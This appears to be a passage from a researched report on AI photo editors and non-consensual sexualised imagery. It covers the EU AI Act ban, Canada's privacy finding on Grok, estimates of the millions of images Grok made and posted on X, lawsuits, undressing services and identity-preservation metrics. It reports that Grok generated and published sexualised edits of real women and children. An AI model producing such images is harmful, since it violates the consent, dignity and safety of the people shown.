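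The ban prohibits selling or releasing a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, as with an undressing service. It also applies when such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. The possibility of misuse alone does not make an editor illegal. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

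For a company that runs its editor on its own servers, the filters described earlier are obvious candidates for safeguards. Open-weight editors are a harder case because they can run without those filters. If such a model makes realistic nudes without modification, its developer can't easily argue that misuse required significant technical changes, and would have to point to safeguards in the model itself. Under the recitals, open-source release is taken into account in judging which corrections are reasonable. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to apply the ban explicitly to misuse of open-weight models and to gateway pages.

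The AI Act prohibits the use of a system only when a "deployer" uses it to make such material. Its definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager at home who edits a photograph to make a classmate appear nude therefore falls mainly under national criminal law, and the ban applies to the companies that supplied the tool.

Fines go up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For most companies the limit is the higher figure, but *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million. A small undressing service with a turnover of €5 million could face at most €350,000, which is a rather mild penalty for a business whose whole purpose is illegal. Losing access to its customers would probably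 hurt such a service more.

The day after the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU, though one day is too soon to judge the law. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, reasoning that people find these tools through app stores and search engines. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

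### The Canadian finding on Grok

Canada reached a similar result without a new law, by applying PIPEDA, its general privacy law for businesses. In late December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other users had posted. The Privacy Commissioner opened an investigation of X and xAI in January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, millions of them by some estimates. The Commissioner's findings followed in June.

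That law protects information about an identifiable individual and generally requires consent to collect, use or disclose it. The office held that a fake picture counts as such information, even though the body may be invented, because the picture appears to be about a specific person. Its guidelines call for express consent if the information is sensitive, if the use goes beyond what the person would reasonably expect, or if the use creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. Sexualised deepfakes met all three conditions.

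X and xAI had no process for obtaining the subject's consent and argued that they did not need one. They said that users collected and used the information, for personal or artistic purposes, by choosing the photograph and writing the request. The office rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business, and their own privacy policies described how they collected what users upload. The companies therefore had to ensure that there was valid consent.

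The companies' argument has some merit, since people don't generally expect a maker of photo software to check each customer's pictures. But that software runs on the customer's own computer, while Grok received the photograph, made the new picture and, when people used the public @Grok account, published it.

The office conceded that checking consent might be impractical on a general-purpose platform, but it did not accept this as an excuse, because the companies had chosen to design and release the product that way. It reasoned that a company that can't verify consent must reliably prevent the pictures that would need it. Consent still decides which edits are permissible, but the safeguard has to work without knowing whether anyone consented.

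It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond sexual images, because the investigation covered only those. But if a realistic fake is the subject's personal information, so is the picture of the nurse on the ward, and a company that makes it would need some form of consent. Implied consent might be enough for a harmless edit, because Canadian law lets the form of consent vary with the sensitivity of the information and the person's expectations. The principle would be hard to follow if it applied to every picture of every bystander.

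The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended suspending Grok's image model until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and kept the model running, though they added safeguards and promised quarterly reports. The office recorded the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. In a news release on the case, it called for laws with financial penalties and the power to make orders.

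### How a system could check

The simplest check is to ask the uploader. A service can have users tick a box declaring that everyone in the picture has agreed, or it can put the same condition in its terms. xAI's acceptable use policy, for example, prohibited depicting people "in a pornographic manner" before the scandal. A declaration gives the company grounds to close an account afterwards and may make a careless user reconsider. It is nearly worthless as evidence of consent, because it comes from the one person with a reason to lie. It is also unlikely to satisfy the EU standard on its own, because the provider must show that its safeguards actually reduce the material.

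A service can instead get verified permission from the person shown. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, users who wanted to appear in its videos first recorded themselves so that the company could confirm who they were. They could then choose who was allowed to use their likeness, and could withdraw permission later. Under the EU recitals, a service whose purpose is intimate imagery should have means for "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person shown. An anonymous undressing site would have to fundamentally change its business to do this.

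This works well when the user picks a person from a list of those who have agreed. An editing system instead receives an arbitrary photograph and would have to run face recognition to check whether the people in it are on the list, which raises the same privacy problem as opt-out lists. If the system allows edits to pictures of people who never enrolled, it protects only those who knew to sign up, but if it refuses, it blocks most family photographs. Permission to use someone's likeness is also usually broader than permission for a particular edit, so a register of willing people would still fall short of consent to "that generation or manipulation" unless the subject could approve the finished picture.

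X has tried a third way, a setting that blocks Grok from editing a post. Whoever posted the picture controls the setting, and that person is often not the subject. The nurse could not switch off edits of a picture on the hospital's account, and a harasser who posts her photograph has no reason to. The setting does not cover a copy that somebody saves and gives to another company's editor, so at best it lets honest users know that a picture is off limits. It also allows edits unless the poster objects, whereas consent in the EU sense requires the subject to agree.

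None of these methods establishes consent for an arbitrary upload. This matters less for intimate images, because a general-purpose editor can refuse to make any of them, and people who want them can use other tools. Refusing all ordinary edits would be a poor solution, so in practice editors rely on the uploader's word.

### Where consent gives no clear answer

The people in a group photograph may not all agree to an edit. The Canadian office has held that pornography sites should ensure that everyone shown has consented, and the EU wording leads to the same result, since each identifiable person has a separate claim. One partner therefore can't consent to an intimate image on behalf of both. Requiring everyone's consent for ordinary edits would be excessive. A couple who brighten their wedding picture do not need permission from all 80 guests. If they erase a former friend from the back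 row, he may feel slighted, but it is hard to argue that they needed his permission. Technical checks also become less reliable as the number of people grows. A system that correctly matched each enrolled person 95 percent of the time would clear all five people in a group only about 77 percent of the time, if its errors were independent.

Consent is irrelevant to sexual edits of children. The EU's second prohibition makes no exception for consent, only for conduct that national law treats as lawful, such as police work. Parents normally decide on everyday edits, and they may decide badly, for instance by posting a comic edit that embarrasses the child years later. A system can't tell a parent from any other adult with a photograph of a child. OpenAI's early ban on editing uploaded photographs of children, described above, removed the need to tell them apart, but it also blocked parents'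 edits.

The dead can't consent to anything new. The EU ban depends on the consent of the person shown and doesn't let relatives give it on that person's behalf. EU data protection law does not cover the dead, so it is uncertain whether a dead person counts as an identifiable natural person under the ban. De Ruiter's test works better in this case than a requirement of actual consent, because people who knew someone can often say with some confidence how that person would have felt about a picture.

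A man who asks the editor to repair a torn photograph of his late grandmother doesn't have her permission, but almost nobody would think he needs it. The edit respects the setting in which the family took and kept the picture, and she would probably have been pleased. The remaining concern is more about her identity than her consent. Where the tear crosses her face, the editor has to invent what was there, so the family may end up treasuring a picture that doesn't quite look like her.

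A satirical edit of an official may be acceptable even if the official refuses consent. If a president could veto every unflattering montage, there would be little satire. The EU ban mostly avoids this problem because it covers neither clothed pictures nor cartoonish bodies, but it has no exception for satire. It therefore covers a realistic nude of a minister riding a dragon, because the person looks real even though the scene does not. This seems right, since a satirist can make the same point with a drawing, and the 46 women whom Shultz and colleagues identified show how readily women in politics become the subjects of sexual images. The better objection to realistic pictures of clothed officials in invented scenes is usually that they deceive the public, and that objection doesn't depend on the official's consent.

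The opposite case is a person who has sold the use of her likeness, such as a brand ambassador whose contract lets a clothing company use and adapt her photographs in its advertising. Suppose the company uses AI to produce a picture in which she appears undressed. Under the EU standard, her contract is not enough consent for a picture that exposes intimate parts, because a general clause about adapting images is neither explicit nor specific to that manipulation. If the picture shows her in underwear with her intimate parts covered, the ban does not apply, and she would have to rely on the contract or on national law. A court would then have to decide what she could reasonably have expected when she signed.

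## Sexual abuse made from uploaded photographs

Most of the public evidence that people use photo editors to abuse others comes from Grok, xAI's chatbot. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X had Grok's public account turn photographs of other people, mostly women, into sexualised images, which the account posted publicly. Private editing tools leave no public record, so this is one of the few cases that outsiders have been able to count.

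### Grok on X, from May 2025

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that users were asking Grok to undress women in pictures on X, and that Grok was publicly posting versions of them in bikinis or lingerie. This became a trend only in late December. X users received a new editing feature on 29 December, according to the Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok generated 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

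The company's first response is unclear. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from the Grok account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. But a chatbot runs that account, so the post is weak evidence of what anyone at xAI thought. Journalists who wrote to xAI got an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history and didn't mention the images.

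Some of the worst requests had little to do with nudity, so a filter that looks for exposed skin would miss most of what is cruel about the requested pictures. Users asked for blood and bruises on women. Indicator reports that Grok accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor, and that it added a bikini to a photograph of the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis.

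X's first limit, on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), restricted image replies from the Grok account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply. But paying users could still undress people in photographs, as Futurism pointed out, and everyone else could still use the edit button, the Grok website and the Grok app.

The second limit came on 14 January, when X announced that the Grok account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for any user. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the Grok app and website still made sexual content in private. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had meanwhile blocked Grok, but all three restored access by 1 February.

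Reports of abuse continued through the year, although by 19 March xAI had put Grok's image tool behind a subscription on its website and app as well. In June, Wired found Grok still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia state investigators got inconsistent results when they tried the tool shortly before the state sued in November. Reuters also retested Grok, and its results are discussed with the evidence on refusals.

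### How many images

Estimates of the scale differ by a factor of almost 200 when converted to an hourly rate, mainly because they measure different things.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks, an AI detection company | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it observed | About one a minute | 60 |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Requests to put women in bikinis | 102 | About 600 |
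| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudified images | 6,700 an hour | 6,700 |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million | About 11,400 |

The Reuters figure is the easiest to interpret but the narrowest. It covers one kind of request over ten minutes, and some of the attempts it counts may have failed. It measures editing directly, because it counts requests to change pictures of women. Oh's rate covers a full day, so it does not depend on the hour chosen, but that day fell near the height of the trend, and multiplying the rate up to a month would overstate the total.

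The two largest figures are extrapolations. The New York Times ran 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January through two AI models, one to find images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. Reporters checked a selection by hand. They chose 41 percent as a conservative estimate of the share that were sexual images of women, and applied it to the 4.4 million images from the nine-day period.

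The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and used an AI-assisted analysis to class 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. It applied this share to an estimated 4.6 million images to reach a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Chance variation in the sample could move the total by only about 1 percent either way. The classification is a bigger source of doubt. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the definition, which includes any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear and so would cover Musk's picture of himself in a bikini.

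The Center also did not look at the prompts or the original photographs. It therefore couldn't tell edits from images that Grok made out of text alone, or say whether a source photograph was already sexualised, or whether the subject had agreed. News reports often shorten its result to three million non-consensual deepfakes, which is a claim the Center did not make. (The Center and Musk have a history. He sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and a court dismissed the case.)

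AI Forensics, whose finding on minimal attire is cited above, examined another 20,000 images, made between 25 December and 1 January. Most of that period came before the large increase in numbers, so the sample shows that the pattern was already established by then.

### What the figure of 23,000 children counts

The Center's most quoted number, an estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children, comes from multiplying the 101 such images in its sample by about 231. Sampling error is proportionally much larger for so small a count, and the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 even if the Center classified every image correctly.

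These are sexualised images of people who looked clearly under 18, by the same definition that includes swimwear, and are not a count of child sexual abuse material as criminal law defines it. The Center's examples include a schoolgirl's selfie altered to show her in a bikini and a picture of six young girls in micro bikinis. Its researchers also took steps to avoid viewing abuse material, so the method was poorly suited to counting it.

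Later texts have described the Center's finding less precisely. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the Center and writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. Some of the images may well meet a legal definition, since definitions vary by country and some cover more than nudity. But the source doesn't establish how many do, and "at least" presents an estimate as a minimum. Musk's denial on 14 January was too narrow. He said that he knew of no *naked* underage images from Grok, which could be true without accounting for any of the 101 images.

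AI Forensics used a different test and found that about 2 percent of its sample appeared to be 18 or younger, a group that includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. Thirty images showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

These counts may leave out the more serious material. AI Forensics also analysed 800 pieces of content recovered from Grok's website and app, and found that almost 10 percent showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activities. The 800 items are not a random sample, and nobody has said how many were made from photographs of real children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child sexual abuse material online, reported that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

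### What the design of the feature contributed

Tools that could undress a person in a photograph existed before December 2025, and Grok had been able to do something close to this since May. The 14-fold rise must therefore be explained by how X offered the edit rather than by the ability to make it.

Easy access to photographs was part of the problem. With most editors, an attacker has to find a photograph, save it and upload it. On X, the editor was built into the site where the photographs were posted, so an attacker could skip the upload and have any public picture edited with a one-sentence request.

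Publication was probably more important. When someone requested an edit in a reply, the Grok account posted the result under the subject's own picture, where her followers would see it. Unlike a private tool, it delivered the image to the audience most able to hurt her, showed other users that the request worked, and gave them wording to copy.

Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises a complaint filed in California in November by Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of a website for Muslim women. She had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. She alleges that several accounts replied with requests for sexual versions and that Grok posted them underneath, including one that showed her without her hijab. The complaint says that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. No court has tested these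 claims.

The edit button and Musk's picture arrived two days apart, so image counts can't separate the effect of easier access from that of publicity. The paywall is better evidence of the effect of access. It left Grok's abilities unchanged but put a modest price on using them in replies, and the number of images fell significantly. This supports the earlier argument that the money or effort an edit requires largely determines how many people make one.

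Understaffing may also have contributed. Vergnolle reports, citing internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the product had tens of millions of monthly users.

### X's case that the user is responsible

X has consistently said that responsibility lies with the person who writes the prompt. In January a spokesperson said that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. In a November statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the company said that such users deliberately broke its terms and were "working aggressively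 to circumvent our safeguards".

This view has some merit, since the user picks the victim and intends the harm. A rule that excused users because a machine made the image would be a bad one.

The comparison with uploading is weaker than it looks, though, because an uploaded picture already exists and the platform can only find it and take it down, whereas an illegal picture requested from Grok doesn't exist until the company's own model makes it. Some plaintiffs therefore argue that the harm arises when the picture is generated, and that courts should examine the design of the system. The company is also the only party that can intervene at that moment. As described earlier, the Canadian privacy commissioner rejected an argument from the companies that was similar to the uploading comparison.

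The claim about circumvention is only partly accurate. People did exchange tips for getting past the filters, for example on Telegram. But users who asked for bikinis in public replies in early January were not circumventing anything, because X did not ban those pictures until 14 January. The company's statement refers to explicit images and to minors, but most of the pictures that made the episode notorious showed adults in minimal clothing. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, more broadly accuses the company of treating the lack of safeguards as a selling point, and cites the "spicy mode" under which it marketed sexual content.

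### Where the proceedings stand

Regulators began work within days but have been slow to finish. The table gives the latest known step in each of the main public cases.

| Authority | Basis | Opened | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Online safety law | 12 January 2026 | Public update on 14 October |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | January 2026 | Undecided on 3 December |
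| UK Information Commissioner | Data protection law | 3 February 2026 | Formal investigation |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | February 2026 | Formal investigation |
| California attorney general | State law | 14 January 2026 | Investigation announced |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection law | 23 November 2026 | Lawsuits filed |

Ofcom (2026) published its update nine months after the investigation began, along with news on how X handles reports of hate and terror content.

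The European case depends on a rule that very large platforms must assess the risks of their own services every year. Vergnolle studied X's three reports and found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Across the reports, X treated the protection of minors mostly as keeping children off the platform, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult posts. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X had to assess it in either case. The Commission's decision could settle whether a platform may leave a built-in editor out of its risk report.

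Virginia and Oregon say the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also says that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Oregon law allows up to $25,000 for each wilful violation and Virginia law up to $2,500, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Consumer law does not quite suit this kind of abuse, because it protects people who used Grok or posted on X in reliance on the companies' promises. Someone in an edited photograph who has never had an account may not have relied on those promises.

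Private lawsuits have also multiplied. Women who say Grok made sexual deepfakes of them have brought a proposed class action in California. The judge let them keep their names secret (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*) and refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another proposed class action alleges that xAI reuses abusive outputs as training data (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January, and the British member of parliament Jess Asato sued in June. The courts in these cases have not yet decided whether a company is liable for an edit that a user requested.

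From 1 August, Minnesota banned apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexualised imagery, with fines of $500,000. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reports that xAI challenged the law and lost.

### Dedicated undressing services

Unlike Grok, a general editor that people misused, undressing services are built for this misuse. The user uploads one photograph, usually without writing an instruction, and gets the result in private.

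The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, working for Green members of the European Parliament, ran the check mentioned earlier, which found nine of the ten most popular sites still reachable in the EU. Only one, a site under Estonian law, appeared to have gone. According to NewsIreland.EU, the sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, more than six million of them from the EU.

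Visits are a rough measure of abuse, since one person can account for dozens of them and many visitors presumably leave without making an image. Two comparisons made in January measured Grok's output against what other sites displayed. Oh's analysis found that Grok's hourly output was 84 times that of the five largest deepfake websites combined, which implies about 80 images an hour for those sites. Conger and colleagues compared Grok with one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, since closed, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Neither comparison captured the output of undressing services, which send the picture to the customer instead of displaying it. If only one visit in ten led to an image, the leading services would have produced 3.8 million in October. That share is invented for illustration, but it shows that Grok may have been exceptional mainly in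 its openness and speed.

App stores have treated undressing apps and general assistants differently. Apple and Google had removed undressing apps by other developers, Engadget notes, but in January they kept Grok despite an open letter from 28 advocacy groups. Removing a general assistant because some people abuse one of its features is a bigger step than removing a single-purpose app, which is little loss to anyone, but the stores' policies prohibit the resulting content in both cases.

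### Classmates and other children

A pupil can target another pupil using a class photograph or a picture from a group chat. School cases are the clearest examples of abuse that depends on a source photograph, because a text-to-image model cannot produce the likeness of a particular 14-year-old from her name alone.

They are also hard to handle because the person who made the image is often a child too. According to a 404 Media headline from May 2025, no one knows how to deal with "student-on-student" abuse material. A criminal charge designed for adult offenders may be too harsh for a 13-year-old who typed a sentence, but a school that treats the edit as a prank fails the girl in the picture. The EU ban does not cover pupils who make such edits at home.

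Three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026 over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. They say he altered the pictures without their knowledge. All counts of victims of such editing are too low, because the person pictured takes no part in the edit and may never learn of it.

In Ireland, which has about five million people, the police had 200 investigations into Grok images by mid-January and 244 by early March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. These are reports under investigation, not established crimes. The subject was also in the news every day during this period, which encourages people to come forward.

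### How common it is, and what it does to people

None of the counts above measures prevalence, the share of people to whom this has happened, because one person can appear in many images. Conger and colleagues saw images of well-known actresses and musicians and of apparently ordinary X users, but did not estimate how many different people the images showed.

The study of the European Parliament discussed earlier is more useful here because it started from a complete list of members. The 50 members it linked to deepfake pornography make up 7 percent of the parliament. Politicians are far more exposed than most people, so this figure is a poor guide to the rate in the general population. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to survey a representative sample, and even then they would miss people who don't know that such images of them exist.

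The evidence on harm comes mostly from individual women's accounts, which show the kinds of harm but not how often they occur. On 5 January, one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised picture of herself. Another told the BBC she felt dehumanised. St. Clair reported that users had altered a photograph of her as a child.

Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint describes a harm that can't be measured by how much skin an image shows. It says that removing her hijab targeted her religious identity, and that other versions had a racial slur and an insult written on her forehead. When she went to the police, they advised her to make her account private. The advice was sensible, but she ran a public website, and following it meant becoming less visible because of what strangers had done to her picture.

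The women who brought the class action feared harm and retaliation if their names became public, and the judge accepted that this fear was reasonable. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, the image often stayed available to anyone who had its URL.

### What this record says about editing

The evidence that the abuse came from editing is strong but indirect. The increase followed a new editing feature, the requests that Reuters counted concerned pictures of women, and the complaints describe replies under real photographs. Some of the subjects were private people whom no model could depict from their names alone. The Center also identified Taylor Swift and Kamala Harris in its sample, but images of them are weaker evidence because Grok might have generated them without a photograph.

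A rough calculation supports this. At its earlier rate, Grok would have produced about 7 percent of the 4.4 million images. Most of the additional images were probably edits, but the publicity could also have attracted people who typed descriptions of invented women, and the counts would include the pictures they generated.

Whether editing attracts *more* abuse than text-to-image generation is another matter, and here the record runs out. Let *w* be the share of Grok's images that were edits, *e* the share of edits that were sexualised, and *t* the same share for images made from text alone. The Center's result gives a single equation:

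$$0.65 = w\,e + (1 - w)\,t$$

If 90 percent of the images were edits, *e* must lie between 61 and 72 percent, but *t* could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because there would be too few text-only images to affect the total much. A larger share of edits would therefore make these figures less informative about generation.

A fair comparison would need a sample of images from one service over one period. Each image would have to be labelled as an edit or a generation, and judged on whether it showed an identifiable real person who had not agreed. xAI has the prompts and source photographs needed to tell edits from generations, but the second judgement would be difficult even for xAI because it has no record of consent. The comparison would need to count victims as well as images, because the Center would count a sexual picture of an invented woman the same as one of a classmate.

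## How edits change who a person appears to be

An edit doesn't have to be sexual to misrepresent someone. People use the phrase "changing someone's identity" for at least three operations, which do different kinds of damage:

1. **False circumstances.** The editor keeps the face and changes the facts around it, such as the subject's expression, clothing, company or location.
2. **Altered features.** The editor changes the face or body, but the picture still passes as the subject.
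3. **Invented face.** The photograph shows no usable face, because of a mask, blur or distance, and the editor makes one up.

An edit that moves a nurse's leaving party onto the ward puts her in false circumstances. If it also gave her the puffy face of a heavy drinker, it would change her features too.

### A true face in false circumstances

On 22 January 2026, the US government announced the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. The Homeland Security Secretary posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looks composed as an officer leads her away. About half an hour later, the White House posted a version of the photograph in which she is crying, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026). Her lawyer, who was present, said she had been calm. Nobody has established which tool made the change,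 because Google's watermark detector gave inconsistent results.

Nearly everything in the altered picture is true, including the woman and the arrest, but her expression is false, and viewers would use it to judge her. A defence lawyer told The Intercept that some people might interpret the tears as guilt, and that the post could conceivably prejudice her case. A second lawyer expected no meaningful sanction from a judge. IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo* reports that Levy Armstrong called it degrading to be reduced to "some scared crying woman". She released her own video of the arrest in response, according to Fortune (2026). Most people have no such video and could only have said that the picture was wrong.

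Adding an object can be as damaging as changing an expression. Later that month, Briceño's *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* examined a picture of Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. A gun in his hand directly affects whether the shooting looks justified.

Courts can punish people for publishing such pictures without any law on AI. In September 2022 the Dutch MP Pepijn van Houwelingen posted an altered photograph that showed two ministers with a Nazi flag. An appeal court in The Hague ordered him to pay €450 for insulting them, according to Dutch News' *Forum voor Democratie MP loses appeal over Nazi flag tweet* (2026). The judges took into account how widely the post had spread. Given the date, the image was probably made by hand, but it would be just as insulting if a model had made it. The sum is small, and the appeal ruling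 came more than three years after the post.

Famous people can be shown in false circumstances without a source photograph. Leiden University's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025) describes images of the party leader in handcuffs or stealing money to give to refugees. Two other Dutch MPs ran the Facebook page that showed them, and some of the responses were death threats.

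Only some fraudulent edits change who a person appears to be. A driver who adds a dent to a picture of his car misleads an insurer without changing how anyone appears. If he changes the date of birth on a photographed identity card, he misrepresents the person it shows, even though the face stays the same.

### Measuring whether a face survives

Researchers usually measure identity preservation with a face-recognition model such as ArcFace. The model turns a face into a list of numbers called an embedding, typically 512 of them. Its developers train it so that photographs of one person produce lists that point in similar directions. The standard comparison of two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

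$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lists' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. The score is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for most pairs of strangers.

In a toy example with invented embeddings of three numbers, the source photograph's embedding is (1, 2, 2). Its length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The other embeddings in the table also have length 3, so the denominator is always 3 × 3 = 9.

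| Face compared with the source | Embedding | Top of the fraction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit with a new hairstyle | (2, 1, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 0.89 |
| Edit that turns the head | (2, −1, 2) | 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 | 0.44 |
| A stranger | (2, 1, −2) | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 | 0 |

If scores above 0.6 count as matches, the changed hairstyle passes and the turned head fails, so the match rate over the two edits is 50 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the rate to 100 percent. Because the rate depends on the threshold, *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) reports it across a range of thresholds.

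They tested commercial editors on about 300 people, comparing each output with an average embedding from several photographs of the person. GPT Image 2 scored 0.68 on edits and Nano Banana 2 scored 0.62. In *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026), a second real photograph of the same person scored 0.677. That test had a different setup, so the scores don't establish that GPT Image 2 has reached the level of a real photograph, but they do show that 0.68 is not a poor score.

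Repeated edits are harder on a face. Over four successive edits, GPT Image 2 fell from about 0.71 to 0.53, and Nano Banana 2 from 0.65 to 0.50. Small faces also suffer. When a face took up less than a tenth of the picture's height, GPT Image 2 scored 0.56, against about 0.71 for larger faces. The people whom an editor is most likely to turn into someone else are therefore those at the back of a group photograph, who probably don't know that anyone is editing it. (Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells a product for preserving identity, and their benchmark puts that product ahead of the rest.)

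#### What the score misses

An editor that returns the photograph unchanged gets a perfect ArcFace score for preserving identity. *LaTo*, a 2025 paper on a face-editing model, gives an example in which the open editor Step1X-Edit barely changed the face and scored 0.984. The paper therefore subtracts a penalty from the score when the change is much smaller than the instruction called for. The original score conflicted with people's judgement in 46 percent of comparisons and the corrected score in 7 percent, although the comparisons were between the paper's own model and a rival.

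Small but important features hardly affect the face-similarity score, so anyone who relied on it alone could miss a broken nose or a new scar. *Envisage* (2026), a paper on simulating nose surgery, reports a similarity of 0.71 between patients' faces before and after a real operation. The surgical area covered less than 4 percent of the picture on average, and the rest of the face dominates the embedding. The paper uses ArcFace only to check that the output still shows the same person, and uses other measures for the nose.

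A high score does not guarantee a likeness either. Cheng and colleagues tested a face-swapping tool that scored 0.715, higher than the real photograph. Yet in 98 percent of comparisons, human raters found that results from the researchers' own method, which averaged 0.601, looked more like the target. The tool works by feeding a face-recognition embedding of the target into the picture, so a high score from another face-recognition model is to be expected. *AlignFace* (2026) presents a similarity measure built to follow human judgement more closely. But human judgement also varies, since a stranger can miss a change that a sister would notice. For their preference study, Ren and colleagues used only raters who knew the person in the picture.

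### Why better preservation is also more dangerous

A woman who wants to see herself with short hair and someone who wants to fake a photo of her crying under arrest both need the result to look like her, so an editor that improves at one task improves at the other. When an editor preserves identity badly, people who know her may notice that something is off, which gives her a little accidental protection. OpenAI and its competitors are removing that protection because their customers reasonably want edited photos of themselves to still look like them.

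Preserving the face more accurately increases the danger most clearly when an edit places a person in false circumstances, because a closer likeness makes the scene more convincing as evidence against them. It also helps someone who wants to alter a feature, because a false scar is more convincing on an otherwise accurate face. When the model invents a face, there is no original to preserve, so a better model only makes the wrong face look more real.

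An editing tool can't reliably check whether a user has the subject's permission, so a developer can't limit accurate preservation of the subject's likeness to users who have it. Preserving likeness less accurately for everyone would spoil millions of harmless edits.

Phota's product goes further in preserving a person's appearance. It builds a profile of the person from several photographs, then uses it with different companies' editors without needing the photographs again. In the company's test, this raised GPT Image 2's score on edits from 0.68 to 0.79. The profile resembles the likeness models described earlier, except that a company holds it and can delete it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that such systems should consider explicit consent, access controls and a way to revoke permission. These safeguards matter more for a profile than for a single edit, because enrolling someone once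 without her knowledge would make every later picture of her more accurate.

### Features that nobody asked to change

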